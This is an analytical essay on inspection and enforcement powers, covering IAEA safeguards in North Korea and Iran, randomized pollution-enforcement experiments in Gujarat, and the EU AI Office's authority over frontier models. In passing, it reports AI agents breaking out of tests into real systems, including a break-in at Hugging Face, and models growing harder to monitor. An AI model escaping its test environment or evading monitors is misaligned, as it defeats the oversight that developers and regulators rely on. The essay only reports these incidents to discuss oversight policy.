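North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors took samples at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site, and their analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite pictures showed two nearby places that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste, and testing that waste might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea really had.

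In February 1993 Hans Blix, the Agency's director general, requested a special inspection of both places. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. The Board declared access essential and urgent and gave the country a month to comply. On 12 March, North Korea announced it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. The Board found the country in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council.

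In May the Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. China abstained, and its veto power was an obstacle to sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The next year it unloaded its reactor's spent fuel without letting the Agency take the measurements it needed to reconstruct the reactor's history.

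The Agreed Framework, an October 1994 deal with the United States, settled the dispute for a time. North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring, and in return it was to get fuel oil and two power reactors. It could put off full inspection until work on those reactors was well advanced, a stage the work never reached. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors never gained the access to the two waste sites that Blix had requested.

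Blix's demand brought the problem to governments that could offer reactors or threaten war, and the freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for about eight years. The Agency could not have obtained the freeze itself, but the governments that did were willing to postpone the inspection to get it.

### The Additional Protocol

Iraq had shown that inspectors needed to look for undeclared activities. In 1992 the Board asked states to report new facilities earlier. In May 1997 it approved a model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a state can sign alongside its safeguards agreement.

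A state with a protocol has to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Iraq would have had to account for the other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors can ask to visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory identify the enrichment level of uranium particles too small to see. The Agency already took such samples inside declared facilities, and the protocol lets it take them elsewhere.

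States can still limit what inspectors see, for instance to protect commercial secrets. If a state cannot give access to an undeclared place that the Agency wants to sample, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency in some other way. Inspectors still have no power to force their way in if a guard turns them away.

The protocol is a separate treaty, so it binds only the states that accept it. The Board cannot add obligations to an existing treaty by majority vote. More than 140 states have a protocol in force. A government with a secret programme has the strongest reason not to sign, and North Korea never did. But refusing to sign is weak evidence of such a programme, since Brazil has refused for years while accepting inspections of its declared material.

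### Iran's loss of inspectors

Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but has never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again from 2016 under a deal that limited its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, and the Agency lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

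Iran also stopped following the stricter rule on new facilities, which requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build. The older rule let states wait until 180 days before the facility was due to receive nuclear material. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the director general's June report to the Board, describes Iran as the only state not following the stricter rule among those with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement. The Agency has therefore received no early design information for the new reactors Iran has announced.

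Meanwhile the Agency was investigating Iran's past undeclared nuclear activities. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) traces this work back more than two decades and says a major new investigation began in 2019. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and sites amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material.

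On the same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the Agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that no circumstances could suspend the safeguards agreement. His reply asserted the Agency's formal authority but did not reopen any of the bombed sites to inspectors.

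Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo that September on steps for resuming inspections. Later that month UN sanctions returned through a mechanism that the 2015 deal's negotiators had designed to get around the veto. Britain, France and Germany had notified the Security Council in August that Iran was seriously breaking the deal. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could veto continued relief but not the sanctions. Russia and China tried and failed to delay the return, and they and Iran reject its legality.

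The sanctions did not get the inspectors back into the bombed sites. On 20 November 2025 the Board asked the Agency for regular reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. This changed little, because Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran still admitted inspectors elsewhere, and CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* reported in February 2026 that they had been at least once to every facility left unharmed by the June attacks, except a power plant under construction. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February stopped all inspections for a time.

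### What the Agency could verify in 2026

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. During the period covered by the June 2026 report, inspectors got into only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which they visited from 1 to 3 June. The Agency could give only an estimate of Iran's enriched uranium as it stood on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began:

| Enriched uranium | Estimated amount on 13 June 2025 |
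|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 2% uranium-235 | 2,391.1 kg |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 60% | 440.9 kg |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 kg |
| Total | 9,874.9 kg |

Uranium hexafluoride is the compound that centrifuges enrich. The 60% material matters most because it is already close to weapons grade, which is usually about 90%. If all of it is at 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the Agency's 25 kg threshold. ThePrint also reported that the material would be enough for ten weapons after further enrichment, and that the Agency and Western powers believe most of it survived.

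These figures are estimates of Iran's past stockpile. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material before the war, and the IAEA calculated the other 8 kg from operating records. But the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran has now, where it is or whether enrichment has stopped. It also could not count Iran's centrifuges, because inspectors had not entered the workshops for more than five years.

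Satellites let the Agency observe some activity without Iran's consent. Commercial images showed regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. In February 2026 the Agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that they had come under illegal attack. Inspectors would still have to go inside to weigh the uranium.

As of its latest report, on 13 November, the Agency still did not know exactly where the newly declared Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. By then, about 17 months had passed since anyone outside Iran could check uranium whose loss the Agency aims to detect within a month.

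Iran let inspectors return to Bushehr, the plant that worries other governments least, from 12 to 15 September. The plant runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5% (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026), so Iran gives up little by letting them see it.

### How much a refusal proves

A state's refusal to admit inspectors can be useful evidence. Suppose ten of 100 states are hiding weapons work, and nine of those ten refuse a special inspection, while only 5% of the 90 honest states refuse. On average, 13.5 states would refuse, nine of them hiding weapons work. A refusal would therefore raise the probability that a state is hiding such work from 10% to 67%.

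Now suppose honest states also fear an attack, and 60% of them refuse. On average 63 states refuse, and only nine of those, or one in seven, have something to hide. A refusal is now much weaker evidence that a state is hiding something.

Iran made an argument of this kind in November, when it told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Israel and the United States have already bombed those facilities, so the threat is real, and it gives even a government without a weapons programme a reason to keep its uranium hidden. But suspicion of Iran starts well above 10%, because the Board had found it in non-compliance before the first attack. Iran could also report what happened to its uranium without immediately admitting inspectors to every site. The safeguards agreement requires such a report, and the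 Agency has asked for it repeatedly.

Iraq shows that obstructing inspectors does not prove a state is hiding weapons. Its government hindered inspectors for years, and many foreign officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, but the country had not revived its nuclear programme.

When inspectors rely on other governments for enforcement, states can also become less willing to admit them. In 1999 journalists revealed that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Iraq. Iran now complains about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insists that the Agency keep what it learns confidential. An air force could use an inspector's list of buildings to choose targets. The Agency needs powerful governments to deter states from refusing inspections, but the more readily those governments use force, the more a state risks by letting inspectors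 in.

### The Finnish-Norwegian proposal for an AI institution

Finland and Norway want countries to consider an international body for the most capable AI models. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), followed several incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests and into real systems. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed it by 22 September. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed it.

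The signatories ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross agreed thresholds of capability. Stanciuc describes the middle task as verifying compliance, but the wording is looser. A body could enable verification by approving methods or training evaluators, without inspecting anything itself. Set against the powers of nuclear inspectors, the proposal leaves most questions open:

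| Power | Standard safeguards agreement | With an Additional Protocol | Iraq under Resolution 687 | Proposed AI institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect declared sites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Would "enable verification" |
| Inspect undeclared sites | Only if the state agrees to a special inspection | At short notice, within limits | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Remove or destroy what it finds | No | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
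| Respond to a refusal | Report to the Security Council | Report to the Security Council | Report to a Council already imposing sanctions | Could convene states over capability thresholds |

The statement separately calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and to give independent evaluators "sufficient access". It does not specify who would decide what is sufficient or what would happen to companies that refused. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, already has legal power to demand access to models. These gaps are understandable in an early political appeal, but negotiators would have to fill them before the institution could do even what the IAEA does in a cooperative country.

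AI inspectors would also need something to count. Nuclear accounting works because uranium that leaves one store must arrive somewhere else. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inspector might find nothing missing. Large data centres are harder to hide than a copied model, and inspectors could check how a company uses its computing power. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders that asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' statements about computing power and test results.

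The strongest opposition comes from the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he called AI bigger than the industrial revolution and said he would not stifle its growth, but that the Justice Department would watch it closely. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

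*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, answered the objection about innovation by arguing that innovation depends on trust, which good regulation builds. Her argument may persuade some companies, but it doesn't answer Kratsios, who objects to international control itself. China does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026). The United States has made a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents, so it does not reject all cooperation.

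By late November the EU was renewing its efforts, hoping that the Democrats' midterm victory would make Washington more receptive. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Without American consent, either body could set standards for its members and test models that companies chose to submit, but it would have no right to inspect the American laboratories that build many of the most capable models. If it reported a refusal to the Security Council, the United States could veto any response.

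## Pollution inspectors in Gujarat: experiments that changed one capacity at a time

Pollution inspectors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, can get into the factories they oversee, unlike nuclear inspectors, who often fail because a government shuts them out. Their agency, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, can order a factory to close or have its electricity cut off, yet many factories still broke the pollution limits. Between 2009 and 2021, economists working with the board ran three field experiments. The first changed who supplied the board's information, the second how often it inspected, and the third how it punished. The plants that received each change were chosen at random, so the results are better evidence of cause and effect than the history of a single court or company.

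### When a plant complies

Suppose a plant's managers care only about money. They will obey a pollution limit when obeying costs less than the penalty they can expect for disobeying:

A < d × p × F

Here A is the cost of abatement, meaning the filters, chemicals and labour that reduce pollution. d is the chance that the regulator detects a violation, p is the chance that a penalty follows detection, and F is what the penalty costs the plant. Of the five capacities, d depends on access, while p and F make up the sanction.

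Take a plant that would have to spend 100,000 rupees a year on abatement. The figures are invented:

| Penalty | Cost to the plant (F) | Chance of detection (d) | Chance that the penalty follows (p) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate fine, usually imposed | 300,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 120,000 |
| Closure, rarely ordered | 5,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 25,000 |
| Closure, rarely ordered, with twice the detection | 5,000,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 50,000 |
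| Permanent closure, never ordered | 50,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the moderate fine makes the plant comply. Permanent closure is the harshest penalty in the table, but it has no effect because the managers know the regulator will never order it, even if inspectors catch every violation.

The formula treats p and F as independent, but regulators are often less willing to impose more severe penalties. Closing a textile mill puts its workers out of a job, and the official who orders the closure can expect protests and perhaps a lawsuit. Raising the maximum penalty may therefore lower the penalty that plants expect.

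### Auditors whom the plants no longer chose

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. At many of them, a private auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the board. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors had probably never taken the samples. The board considered the reports unreliable and gave them only a cursory review. Because the board did not follow up on the reports, industry went to court to have the audit requirement abolished, but lost.

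The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 233 of them had to accept four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
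4. In the second year, the auditor's pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the audit matched these second measurements.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false reading would reassure the board without looking suspiciously good.

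The four changes reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at the treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, from about 57%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The plants that cleaned up were mainly those far above the limit. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard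 deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue for keeping the extreme readings because the same plants had tested badly at other times.

The dirtiest plants responded most because the board was more likely to threaten them with severe penalties. Closure warnings and orders to disconnect the power made up less than 10% of its actions on readings up to 1.5 times the limit, but over 70% of its actions on readings more than ten times the limit.

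Suppose such an action costs a plant 400,000 rupees, abatement costs 100,000, and honest audits raise the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.5. For an extreme polluter with p = 0.7, the expected penalty rises from 56,000 to 140,000 rupees, so cleaning up becomes worthwhile. For a slight violator with p = 0.1, it rises only from 8,000 to 20,000, which is still less than the cost of abatement, so the plant does not clean up. Both values of p are too high, because the board's figures leave out cases in which it did nothing, but the difference between them would produce the pattern the researchers found.

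Better information therefore reduced pollution where the board was already willing to punish. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy, which suggests the bonuses had their own effect. According to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, the board added random assignment, independent pay and random checks to its audit guidelines in January 2015.

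### Twice as many inspections

The second experiment ran alongside the first and tested a common remedy for weak enforcement, sending more inspectors. In 2008 about 40% of the plants in the study had received fewer inspections than the rules prescribed. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the researchers gave the board the resources to reach the minimum at a random half of 960 heavily polluting plants. Each of these plants was guaranteed one extra inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. The board could not choose which of them got the extra visits. 3ie (2019), a body that funds evaluations of development programmes, reports that recently retired board staff helped carry out the extra visits, and that the average number of inspections per plant rose from about two a year to four.

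The extra visits turned up more violations, and the board sent more citations and more threats of closure. But the plants were no more likely to receive an actual penalty, according to Duflo and colleagues' description of their replication data. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that compliance rose only slightly. Average pollution in the final survey was almost the same in both groups.

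A citation demands an explanation but costs the plant nothing directly. The *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* therefore counts letters, citations and notices of closure within 15 days as warnings. Only an order to close immediately, or the loss of water or electricity, counts as punishment. The board already knew of far more violations than it punished. In 2008 it had on file a pollution reading above the limit for about 34 of every 100 plants in the comparison group, but it issued only seven or eight closure orders per 100 plants.

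The officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were in the experiment, and they treated similar findings similarly in both groups, which suggests they did not simply ignore the extra reports. At each point where they could take a case further, they dropped it about 83% of the time. Even when the latest reading was more than five times the limit, they dropped it about 70% of the time.

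When the board did pursue a plant, the process could be long. In one case its closure orders worked, but the case took more than nine months and four inspections. The board inspected the plant in September 2008 and ordered it to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment within about two weeks, but the board found this inadequate and issued a second closure order in May. The board lifted the order in June, after the plant changed its production process.

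The inspectors' freedom to choose their targets, which the random visits removed, turned out to be valuable. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the board used this freedom to concentrate on the worst polluters, although it could have been a cover for favouritism or bribes. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that a typical inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

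These estimates come from a model of how the board and the plants behave, so they are less certain than the direct comparison between the two groups. The model also suggests that the board knew little about most plants' pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

The researchers attribute the weak result to poor targeting. That is convincing as long as the board punishes only extreme polluters, since random visits will mostly find ordinary ones. But the visits found many ordinary violations, and random inspection might have worked much better if each had led to a moderate fine. Shortly before the final survey, the board also sent letters reminding some plants of their legal obligations, with no detectable effect.

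### Random safety inspections in California

Random inspections have worked elsewhere. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. All were in hazardous industries. The inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to go out of business.

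Cal/OSHA can fine an employer for an ordinary violation and set a deadline for correcting it, which is probably the most relevant difference from Gujarat. Because it does not have to choose between sending a letter and closing the business, p is higher for the violations a random visit is likely to find.

Fixing a hazard may also cost a Californian employer less, on balance, than cutting pollution costs a factory in Gujarat. A safer workplace saves the employer money, partly because injuries can raise the price of workers' compensation insurance, whereas cleaner smoke mostly benefits a factory's neighbours. An inspector may also point out a hazard the manager had not noticed, such as an unguarded machine. The visit then works partly as free advice, which the employer may follow even without fearing a fine.

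The size of the change in inspections also differed. The Californian study compared randomly inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, while the plants in Gujarat already had about two inspections a year. A first visit may have more effect than a third or fourth. The Californian study did not test these explanations against each other, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from fines.

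### A market with deposits in Surat

The third experiment gave the Gujarat board a moderate penalty that it could use routinely. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) studied 318 large plants in and around Surat, most of which made textiles and burned coal or lignite. Almost all had installed at least a basic device for removing dust from smoke, as the law required, but about 30% still exceeded the emissions limit. Inspectors can easily see whether a plant has a filter, but they can less easily tell whether it runs after they leave.

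The board required all 318 plants to install monitors that measured their particle emissions continuously. The researchers then put 162 of the plants, chosen at random, into a new emissions market, and left 156 under the old rules. The market ran in periods of four to six weeks:

1. The board set a limit on the plants' combined emissions. It began at 280 tonnes a month and later came down to 170.
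2. The board issued permits, each of which allowed a plant to emit one kilogram. It gave 80% of them to the plants free and offered the rest for sale.
3. Plants traded permits, mainly at a weekly auction. A plant that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell permits to one that could not.
4. When the period ended, plants had a week to buy any permits they still needed.
5. The board fined plants 200 rupees for each kilogram not covered by a permit, which was twice the maximum permit price.

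Before trading started, each plant had to pay the board a deposit, which for most plants was 200,000 rupees (about $2,800 at the time). The board took fines out of this deposit, and the plant then had to top it up. Because the board already had the money, it didn't have to collect each fine from an unwilling plant, which would have gained from every delay. A plant that disagreed with a fine would have to argue for the money's return.

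Plants in the market held enough permits in 99% of cases. Before the experiment, only 66% of them had met the old limits. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a dirty plant can comply with the market's rules by buying permits. A better measure is total emissions, which were 20–30% lower for plants in the market than for plants outside it.

The deterrence condition explains this result. Permits at the weekly auctions never cost more than about 16 rupees per kilogram, while the fine was 200 rupees per kilogram. Buying a permit was cheaper than risking the fine if the chance of having to pay it was above 8%. The real chance was far higher, because the monitors ran continuously and the board applied a fixed formula. Switching off a monitor did not help a plant avoid the fine, because the board filled gaps in the data with high estimates and raised those estimates as more data went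 missing.

The board had to prove early that it would impose the fines. In the first period, two plants emitted more than their permits allowed. One was 472 kg short and was fined 94,400 rupees at the market's penalty rate. It paid from its deposit, then replenished it. The other was 3,260 kg short and had never paid its deposit, so the board ordered it to close. It reopened two weeks later, after paying the deposit and a fine of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost.

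The second case shows that even with deposits, the board still needed its older power to close plants. A deposit of 200,000 rupees covers a shortfall of only 1,000 kg, and the board needed a way to make plants pay it. Closure was a more believable threat than it had been under the old rules, perhaps because the plant could reopen quickly by paying a known sum.

In an earlier randomised trial, plants that installed the monitors did not reduce their emissions. Inspectors could use the monitors' readings to decide where to go, but existing rules allowed the board to penalise a plant only on the basis of samples collected in person. This matches the extended Aghion–Tirole model, which predicts that information is worthless to an overseer that cannot get its decisions carried out.

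The deposits explain only part of the drop in emissions. The market also let plants trade, which reduced the cost of abatement by an estimated 11%, and its overall limit turned out to be stricter than the old rules. The researchers attribute the high compliance to the immediate penalties and the fixed formula for fines. That seems likely, but nobody has tested the same deposits and fines without trading.

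The board could still relax a supposedly automatic rule. After a Covid-19 lockdown, it gave extra permits to plants that had been closed but whose missing data had produced high emissions estimates. This was reasonable, since the plants had polluted less than estimated. Without those permits, 37 plants would have broken the rules in that period, and overall compliance would have been 97%. The board later extended the market to the comparison plants. *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that the state is setting up a second market in Ahmedabad.

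### Many small plants and a few powerful firms

The researchers could run these experiments because Gujarat has hundreds of similar plants, none of them very important to the regulator. The first experiment covered only plants with less than about $2 million of capital investment. In the Surat market, 95% of plants each received less than 1% of the permits. When the board closed one of them for two weeks, the closure could hardly have affected the city's economy. A regulator that closed a company that millions of people relied on would harm many of the people it was meant to protect, and the company would know this.

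The plants also dealt with the board over ten trading periods, so the other plants could learn what to expect from the two fines in the first. A regulator that oversees only a few large firms may make one major decision in several years, and its first case may be against a firm that can afford to fight it in court. The fines in the European Union's AI Act, for example, have to deter some of the world's richest companies. The board in Surat could also calculate its fines from a reading in kilograms, while many other kinds of harm have no agreed unit.

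None of the experiments tested whether the board could withstand political pressure. It had chosen to work with the researchers, and the state government had formally approved the market. A powerful firm might respond to a fine by asking politicians to cut the regulator's budget or change its rules, which a small dye works in Gujarat could hardly do alone. A deposit could still help against such a firm, because the regulator would hold the money while the firm appealed. But someone would first have to make the firm pay it, and the board in Surat could do that only because it could close a plant that refused.

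## The EU AI Office and the AI safety institutes: power without staff, expertise without power

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order AI companies to take a model off the European market. Its AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Office has wide formal authority but few staff. Many other governments have set up expert institutes to test AI models but have given them no power to act on the results.

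### The powers that began in August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Every maker must document its model, and the duties are stricter for models with "systemic risk". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Act presumes this class includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although a company can argue that its model is an exception. Makers of these models must also try to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

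Four articles of the Act, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, goes through in turn, set out what the Commission can do to a company:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Require the company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

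The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. If obeying the Act meant delaying a new model at a cost of €600 million, even the maximum fine would deter the company only if it thought the chance of having to pay was above 50%.

The Commission can also fine a company that withholds documents, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. Nuclear inspectors have no power of their own to fine a government that shuts them out.

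### How a case would run

Suppose a company sells a model with systemic risk in Europe, and one of its employees believes that it never properly tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks. The case could go through these steps:

1. The employee tells the Office through its whistleblower tool. In other cases the first sign might be a customer's complaint or the company's own incident report.
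2. The Office requests the test records under Article 91 and sets a deadline. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.
3. If the records don't settle the matter, the Office consults a board of member states' representatives and evaluates the model under Article 92. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and bring in outside experts.
4. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The company can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
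5. If the company disobeys, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, considers its reply and decides on a fine.
6. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The case never starts if nobody tells the Office about the incident. Companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Schwab and colleagues point out that the Act gives model makers no fixed deadline. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for companies that have signed it. The Act also generally exempts testing done before a model's release, which made enforcement uncertain for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to a New York Times article summarised by Uuk.

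Even after a case starts, the company knows far more than the Office and can answer a broad question narrowly. Only someone with technical expertise will notice what is missing. Evaluation is also slow. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, thinks fully investigating a serious incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then the company may have released a newer model.

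Withdrawing a model would be a political decision as well as a technical one. The Office is part of the Commission, which also handles the EU's trade with the United States. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU's large antitrust fines on American technology companies have already irritated President Trump. Withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that had built products on the model. Officials in Gujarat hesitated to close a textile mill for much the same reason.

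The company would have to carry out the withdrawal itself, because the Commission cannot switch off a model running in an American data centre. If the company had published the model for anyone to download, it could not recall the copies.

A court challenge could last years. But EU financial rules require a company that contests a Commission fine to pay it provisionally or provide a guarantee, so the company gains less from delay. This requirement works somewhat like the deposits in Surat. If a company refused to pay, the Commission would need national authorities to collect the money.

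### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers. Some later reports give the date as 1 September, but Borak (2026) had already covered the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The makers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their stricter duties.

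In November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had formally evaluated a model, required a company to change or withdraw one, or fined anyone.

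Critics want the Commission to move faster. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Foo (2026) reported on 31 July that Commission officials disputed this, saying OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the news became public. Even if the officials are right, the Commission knew only because the companies chose to tell it.

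Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter to EU leaders, three campaign groups and several researchers asked the Commission to follow up its questions by using the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, defended its record on 11 September, saying that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. The law also supports a gradual approach, since the Office can evaluate a model to check a company's compliance only if documents are not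 enough. A withdrawal order based on a weak investigation could fail in court, and four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case against a large company.

Still, "fully enforced" is an exaggeration. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies also have no precedent for judging whether the Commission would withdraw a model. In Surat, the board removed similar doubt by issuing two fines in the market's first weeks.

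### Thirty-six people

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three days later, McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. In September, the New York Times counted about 40 people in the Office's AI safety unit. These figures may describe different groups or include people who had not yet started work, but all are small for an office that is questioning more than 30 companies. If a thorough evaluation took six people three months, 36 people could complete 24 a year, as long as they did nothing else.

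Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number of officials from 36 to 160 by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) predicts that, until the team grows, the Office will mostly respond to complaints instead of checking companies systematically. That would leave the Office dependent on outsiders who know enough about a model to complain.

The Office can hire some of the expertise it lacks. It has sought outside contractors for five kinds of systemic risk, and METR is helping it develop ways to assess the risk of losing control of a model. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser. More staff would help the Office find violations, but the extra inspections in Gujarat uncovered many violations without leading to more penalties. The same could happen in Brussels if the Commission's political leaders were reluctant to impose them.

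Member states have been slow too. National authorities will enforce many of the Act's rules on AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point. Ireland has divided the work among 15 authorities, according to The Irish Times (2026). The delay does not limit the AI Office's power over general-purpose models, and it matters less while the high-risk rules are on hold.

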